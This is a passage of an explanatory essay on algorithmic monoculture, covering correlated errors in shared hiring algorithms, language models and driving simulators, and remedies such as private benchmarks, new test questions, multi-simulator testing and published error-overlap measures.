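Firms do worse with a shared score, though. When firms score applicants separately, a strong applicant has many chances to impress one of them, so with enough firms almost everyone hired is among the best, provided that wildly wrong scores are rare. With a shared score, a strong applicant who would otherwise almost certainly have found a job can miss out altogether because of one unlucky score. Peng and Garg also say that their results don't address the worry that one widely used algorithm could spread a racial or social bias.

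Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by having language models rank real resumes. As predicted, applicants ended up at firms they liked better when every firm used the same model, and firms hired worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. However, firms hired best when each used the latest model from one of five companies, even though their mistakes were more alike than those of a random selection of models. The latest models were also more accurate, and in this experiment accuracy mattered more than variety.

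### Rejected by everyone

Critics of monoculture worry most about systemic exclusion, which happens when every decision-maker rejects the same person. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 20 firms used language models to rank applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰).

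That gap is measured against random choice, which is a strange standard for hiring. If all 20 firms judged merit perfectly, they would interview the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75%. The exclusion rate alone therefore can't show whether the models made the same mistakes or correctly rejected the same weak applications. Bommasani and colleagues made a similar point in 2022 with the example of people who apply to be lawyers without having passed the bar exam.

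The best evidence from real hiring has the same limitation. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers through one screening company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics used the results to decide whether to recommend them. It had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so most positions shared a model with at least one other. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If the decisions had been independent, with the overall rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have got none. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% got none, which is also well above chance but amounts to only about 20 people.

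The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the rate of universal rejection matched what independent decisions would produce. This is weaker support than it seems, because the economists had designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, which left employers little to agree about. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers deciding independently would tend to reject some of the same people.

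More varied models wouldn't correct errors in the data they share. Because pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, someone who played badly because of a headache would carry that result into every application during that time, whichever model assessed it. Changing models can still help, however. When pymetrics ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52.

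### The case for monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the usual objections to monoculture are weaker than they look. (Raghavan also co-wrote the paper on the two firms.) They doubt that monoculture increases systemic exclusion, because the number of jobs is roughly fixed. When one firm hires its first choice, that person leaves the pool, and the next firm has to go further down the same list, where it may hire someone the first firm turned down.

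They give a similar reply to the worry about whole groups. It is much more likely that one algorithm will be biased against a group than that 90 algorithms all will. But people can miss out even if no algorithm ranks them last. If 90 firms each hire one person and each has a different favorite, an applicant whom they all rank second will still be unemployed.

They think agency, meaning people's power to improve their own prospects, gives reasons both for and against a single shared algorithm. A single fixed score could leave a rejected applicant with no way to do better next time, but a sensible algorithm would account for new qualifications. Separate algorithms favor people who send more applications, and those people tend to be richer. A single algorithm also gives everyone one target to game, though with several algorithms an applicant could still pick one firm and game its algorithm.

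Hedden and Raghavan take objections about information more seriously. Separate algorithms can bring more information to a market than one algorithm of similar quality, as the two-firm model suggests. They reply that somebody could combine the separate algorithms into one, and the combined algorithm did at least as well in most of their simulations. They admit that combining them may be impractical.

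These arguments are about many users of one algorithm. Only some of the arguments apply when separate developers build different models but share tests.

The defense based on a fixed number of jobs largely fails outside markets like hiring, where a candidate whom one firm hires is no longer available to the next. If one car fails to detect a mattress in the road, the mattress is still there for the car behind, and nothing guarantees that any of the cars will stop. A patient who gets a second opinion gains little if both hospitals' models miss the same tumor. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument depends on opportunities that only one party can take. They give film awards as an exception, since every jury can honor the same actor, and leave medicine to future work.

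They also suggest that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect and remove, because its ranking leads directly to the outcome. Shared tests provide only part of this benefit. If somebody discovers a fault and adds a test for it to a common benchmark, every developer can check for it. But each developer must then repair its own model, and a fault that the benchmark doesn't test for may stay hidden in every model.

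The argument about gaming applies better here. Suppose a developer can spend a month either tuning its model to one test, which adds 10 points on that test and nothing on others, or making a general improvement that adds 3 points on every test. If customers look only at that test, tuning adds more. If they average five tests, tuning adds only 2 points to the average, while the general improvement adds 3. But even with several tests, the developer still has a reason to tune for one if most customers care about that one.

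The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling concerns exploration, or trying options that don't currently look best, and it also fits AI development well. They simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options of unknown quality, always taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option happens to do badly at first, a group that pools all its results may abandon it for good. Separate groups that keep their own records are less likely to all make the same mistake, and in the simulations their combined results identified the better option more often.

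Laboratories that follow the same leaderboard could drop a promising method in this way. They are more exposed to the problem than employers because they can all adopt the same method. Even a little deliberate experimentation reduces the danger, as does a variety of preferences. A laboratory with an unusual goal may therefore keep working on a method that laboratories following the leaderboard would drop.

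Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates everyone else overlooks. A developer has the same incentive to fix a fault that its rivals share, but only if customers can tell that it has done so. When no common test covers the fault, the repair costs money and may not improve any published score.

### What makes a shared mistake costly

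Shared mistakes most clearly do harm when AI systems are used to check each other, because a checker with the same misconception will approve the mistake. Two chatbots that give the same poor advice to different people do no more harm than two that give different poor advice, unless somebody compares their answers and takes the agreement as confirmation.

The timing of failures matters even when no system checks another. Suppose ten hospitals use ten different companies' models to read scans, and each model fails badly on one day in 100. On average there will be one failure every ten days, whether or not the failures coincide. If the failures are independent, a hospital whose model fails can almost always send its scans to another hospital. If they all coincide, then on one day in 100 none of the ten hospitals can read its scans reliably.

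An outage at a common supplier could cause such a day. Bommasani and colleagues warn that an outage could delay hiring at thousands of employers. Models from different companies are less likely to go down at the same time, but they could all meet the same distribution shift, a difference between the situations they trained on and the ones they now face. If hospitals bought a new type of scanner and none of the companies' tests included its images, all ten models might start misreading scans in the same week.

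Human help makes shared mistakes less dangerous if enough people are available and they have time to act. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers almost 17 metres a second, so a remote operator can't stop it from hitting an obstacle it hasn't detected. Even when there is time, many requests at once can overwhelm the staff, as happened to Waymo during the San Francisco power cut. That involved only one company, but several fleets with the same weakness would cause the same rush of requests if they relied on the same emergency workers.

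### When uniformity helps

People can adapt to a mistake they can predict. If every automated car waits too long at junctions, other drivers will soon learn to expect it. Ten companies' cars with ten different habits would be harder to anticipate, even if each habit were slightly better on its own. This applies to mild faults, but a car that doesn't notice pedestrians is dangerous however consistently it behaves.

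Uniformity can also shorten the list of faults to find. Suppose ten companies each run 1,000 cars, and investigators can find and fix one fault a month. If each fleet has a different fault, the last will be on the road for ten months, and the total exposure is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55,000 car-months

If all ten fleets share one fault, investigators need to find it only once. All 10,000 cars are exposed for one month, or 10,000 car-months, which is less than a fifth of the exposure when each fleet has a different fault.

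The calculation assumes that a shared fault is as easy to notice as any other, and that every company repairs its cars as soon as investigators identify it. But people often notice a fault because a rival's product doesn't have it. If all the cars drive past the same kind of warning sign, comparing fleets won't reveal the fault. If the shared fault took more than five and a half months to find, the total exposure would be greater than with ten different faults.

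## What reduces shared blind spots without losing comparability?

Several remedies make test scores more trustworthy, but there is little evidence that any of them makes rival developers' faults less alike. A common test allows comparison because every developer uses it, but this also leads every developer to adapt to it, even without cheating. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when many people try to improve on one benchmark, they end up with techniques that suit that benchmark.

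Keeping questions secret stops developers from preparing for those specific questions, but it doesn't make the test cover more situations. If a driving test never includes a mattress in the road, it won't reveal that a car would hit one, even if its scenarios are secret.

| Remedy | Where researchers have tried it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Systems from many companies | Outsiders can't check the questions |
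| Altered or new questions | Language models from several companies | Difficulty may change along with the questions |
| Several simulators | Research driving software and one industrial pedestrian detector, all in simulation | Computing time and the work of matching the simulators |
| Training models to fail differently | Mathematical proofs only | More data, or less accurate models |
| Publishing how far errors overlap | Researchers have measured overlap across companies, but not the effect of publishing it | Developers could look different by giving worse answers |

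### Leaked questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how badly a public test can fail. The researchers gave base models, which have been through pretraining but not later training, some solved questions and a new one to answer, then let them keep writing. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, though those questions weren't in the prompt. Baidu's model reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from a set of programming problems called HumanEval.

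The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every recited question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Original average | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

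The correction moves ERNIE from first to last, but it is harsh, because ERNIE could have solved some of the recited questions without having seen them. Suppose every model would have failed the same share of the recited questions it got right if it hadn't seen them. On these averages, ERNIE would lose first place if that share were above about 35%, and come last if it were above about 48%. The correction may also be too lenient, since a model can remember a question without reciting it.

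The leaks varied greatly between developers. ERNIE reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, while the other three reproduced none. Leaks like these make scores harder to compare, but they don't necessarily make the models behave alike.

Changing familiar tasks can expose this kind of preparation. The same researchers tested two agents on 89 coding tasks and on altered versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paired routes in Fail2Drive apply the same idea to driving.

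Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder. Researchers could estimate how much by giving both versions to a model whose training ended before the original tasks were published.

### Private questions and public designs

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proposes keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules secret, but publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The proposal is modelled on the SAT, the American university admissions test. The SAT's owner keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

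Test questions are harder to keep secret when the test taker is an AI model. A student may remember a few questions from the SAT, but anyone testing a commercial model over the internet has to send its developer every question. The developer could record them and use them in training. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing private questions regularly and limiting how often each one is used.

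Secrecy can also change what developers work on. Truong and colleagues cite economic research on an employer who gives a worker two tasks without revealing how much each will count towards pay, so the worker has a reason to put effort into both. Similarly, a developer that doesn't know which skills will count most has less reason to neglect any of them. The argument is theoretical, and the paper supports it with case studies, not with an experiment on AI developers.

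The main drawback of private tests is that outsiders have to trust whoever runs them. Scale AI runs private tests of language models and also sells training data to the companies that build them, so its clients' data could resemble its test questions even if nobody intended this. NIST, the American standards institute, has no commercial interest in its face-recognition tests. It keeps the images secret, lets any company enter, and publishes detailed reports on errors, including differences between demographic groups.

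Keeping a test private can also hide its gaps. Barres and colleagues could check whether 522 benchmarks covered certain features of office work because the papers describing those benchmarks were public. If a company kept both a test's questions and its design secret, outsiders couldn't check its coverage. Publishing the design would help only if it were specific. A critic couldn't tell from "driving at night", for example, whether any scenario included an obstacle in the lane.

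*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam whose problems would stay secret until developers had submitted final versions of their systems. Organizers would collect the problems through an open call, run every system in the same harness, and then publish the problems, the scoring code and the harness. Developers couldn't prepare for particular questions, and critics could later look for errors and omissions. Each exam would need new problems, though, so the results of two exams wouldn't be directly comparable.

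### Replacing the questions

Developers already use tests with new questions, including two of the three leading benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' ranking. AIME 2025 comes from an annual competition, and LiveCodeBench collects recently published programming problems. Judging by Cebrian and colleagues' simulation, new benchmarks may also keep a few old ones from dominating.

The protection doesn't last long. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new questions enter training data soon after release, which makes it hard to track progress over time with a stable test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that someone must write each replacement, persuade developers to adopt it and standardize how they run it. It also cautions that nobody has properly measured whether benchmarks are losing their usefulness faster than they used to.

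*FutureBench* (2026) suggests keeping some comparability by running every new model on both a fixed set of old questions and the latest set, and reporting the two scores separately. Combining them would be misleading because a new set may be easier or harder. The old questions show how models compare on identical material, though developers may have trained on them by then, and the new ones provide a fresher check.

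Leaks don't always spoil a comparison. As *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes, scores can rise without changing the order of the models.

Replacing a benchmark's questions mainly protects against memorization. Developers can still train on the test task, and this training seems to explain newer models' lead on MMLU. A new set of mathematics problems also won't show whether a model asks for approval before spending money. Finding a shared blind spot usually requires a different kind of question.

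### Failures that recur in other simulators

In driving research, a test can mislead developers because the simulator is wrong. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested one industrial pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They made the scene, a straight road with one pedestrian, as similar as possible in both. A search program then looked for dangerous situations by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed.

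The search produced 400 collisions or near misses in each simulator. The system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones. When the researchers ran these failures in the other simulator, 78 of the 229 from PreScan (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 from Pro-SiVIC (90%) recurred in PreScan. In 106 of the PreScan scenarios, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. Borg and colleagues advise against relying on a single simulator, but moving the system and the search program from one to the other took considerable work during a two-month research visit.

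*Two is Better Than One* (2023) introduced "digital siblings", a method that searches for failures separately in two simulators and prioritizes those that occur in both. Together, the two predicted failures in a third, more specialized simulation better than either did alone. But the method can spend a lot of time on a failure in one simulator before finding that it doesn't occur in the other.

MultiSim, which Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, developed, checks for agreement during the search. It starts with random roads, each described by the lengths and angles of its segments, and runs the driving software on every road in both simulators. Each road x then gets four scores:

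F(x) = (f₁, f₂, f_d, f_a)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the car's greatest distances from the centre of its lane in the two simulators, f_d is the difference between them, and f_a measures how different the road is from those already tried. MultiSim searches for roads, unlike earlier ones, where the car strays far and by a similar amount in both simulators. It keeps the most promising roads, swaps sections between them, changes some bends and lengths, and tests the results. It repeats this process for up to six hours.

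A road counted as a failure if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres in both simulators. To check that the failures didn't depend on those two simulators, the researchers ran a sample of them five times each in a third, and called a failure valid only if it occurred every time.

| Method | Share of sampled failures that were valid |
|---|---|
| MultiSim | 70% |
| Digital siblings | 65% |
| One simulator | 47% |

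The comparison with single-simulator search overstates MultiSim's advantage. MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, whereas failures from a single simulator had to recur in two. The 65% for digital siblings is a fairer baseline, because those failures had also occurred in two simulators. Searching with one simulator also found more failures in total, and in one case about as many valid ones as the best pair. MultiSim therefore mainly saves developers time on false alarms.

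Results also varied widely around the averages. With the simulators BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for one driving model but only about 25% for another. For the second model, 80% were valid with BeamNG and the Udacity simulator. A team might not know in advance which pair would suit its software.

Agreement between simulators can mislead developers too. Donkey and Udacity both run on the Unity game engine and model the car as a rigid body, so they could share an error in simulating its motion. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and warned that agreement between simulators doesn't establish that a real car would behave the same way.

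Developers can also miss real faults if they ignore failures that appear in only one simulator. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast, simple simulators with slower, more detailed ones on 592 scenarios. The simulators agreed on most scenarios, but nearly always because the car passed in both, and it failed in both in only 1.7%. In a later check of emergency-braking scenarios that the car had passed in the simple simulator, it failed 20% in the detailed one.

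SimFusion predicts when the two simulators will agree and uses the detailed one only when they probably won't. It needed 31% fewer detailed runs than testing in the detailed simulator alone and found about twice as many failures that the detailed simulator confirmed.

Testing in several simulators might discourage habits such as steering towards CARLA's target points, which would be less useful in a simulator without them. But these studies tested whether individual failures were real, not whether developers who use several simulators build cars with fewer shared faults. If two rivals both add the same second simulator, they will also share its blind spots.

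### Training models to fail differently

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether one dataset is enough to train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. If a model fails on an input with probability q, then k models trained on separate datasets all fail on it with probability qᵏ. For three models and a q of 5%, that is 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

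Whether training several models on the same data reduces shared blind spots depends on why the models fail. One cause is the random seed, a number that determines random choices in training, such as the model's starting point. If most seeds lead to the right answer, a model retrained with a new seed will probably get it right. The other cause is gaps in the data. If one street scene in 10,000 contains a mattress, a dataset of 10,000 random scenes has a 37% chance of containing none, and training more models on a dataset without mattresses won't help. With 50,000 scenes, the chance of having none falls to 0.7%.

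The paper proves a guarantee for learning methods that depend little on which dataset they happen to receive. With the same seed and two different datasets from the same source, such a method must give the same answer to an input with probability at least 1 − ρ. The errors then depend mainly on the seed, so new seeds make the models' failures less alike. If q is below 50%, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets,

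P(all k models fail) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Suppose q is 5% and ρ is 0.0001. For at least 99% of datasets, three models will all fail on the input at most 0.13% of the time (0.11³). But the data such a method needs grows roughly with 1/ρ², so in this example it would need tens of millions of times as much data as an ordinary method, ignoring constant factors. Using three separate datasets would take only three times as much data and give a better result.

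Cohen and colleagues therefore consider separate data more practical unless a developer needs such consistency for another reason. A developer who can't collect more data can split what they have, but each model then trains on less data and may be less accurate. Splitting the data also doesn't help with inputs that are hard for every model. Two models trained on separate halves fail on the same input at an average rate of E[q²], the same formula that Eckhardt and Lee derived for separately written programs.

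These results are proofs about yes-or-no decisions, without experiments on real systems. They also assume that one party controls how all the models learn. A company that screens applicants for many employers could divide its data between models, but rival laboratories would have to agree on which data each would use, which would be explicit coordination. Even with divided data, models that started from the same pretrained model could share its faults.

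### Publishing how errors overlap

Besides accuracy, leaderboards could publish how much each model's mistakes overlap with those of its rivals. This should take fairly little extra work when a leaderboard already has every model's answers, as Hugging Face and HELM did for Kim and colleagues' study. Buyers who want one model to check another could then choose a pair whose mistakes overlap less, and a developer could show that it had fixed a fault its rivals still had.

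However, a poor measure of difference would reward bad answers. Cohen and colleagues warn that diversity for its own sake may simply add mistakes. Suppose the leading model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and a buyer is considering three other models to check its answers.

| Checking model | Accuracy | Share of its errors that the leader also makes | Questions both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same 10 errors | 90% | 100% | 10 |
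| Makes the same 10 errors and 10 more | 80% | 50% | 10 |
| Makes 10 different errors | 90% | 0% | 0 |

The second model looks more independent than the first, but it catches none of the leader's mistakes and adds 10 of its own. Similarly, when Hossain and colleagues added weaker models to their panel, the number of effective votes rose but accuracy fell.

The number of questions both models get wrong is more useful, because a model can lower it only by answering correctly where the other fails. It still needs to appear beside accuracy, because a model that guesses at random on four-option questions will correctly answer about a quarter of the 10 questions the leader missed. That leaves 7 or 8 joint failures, even though the guessing model gets about three quarters of the whole test wrong.

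Measuring how much models' blind spots overlap requires giving the models the same test. Developers would have less chance to adapt to that test if its questions were private or new, but the result would still cover only the situations in the test.
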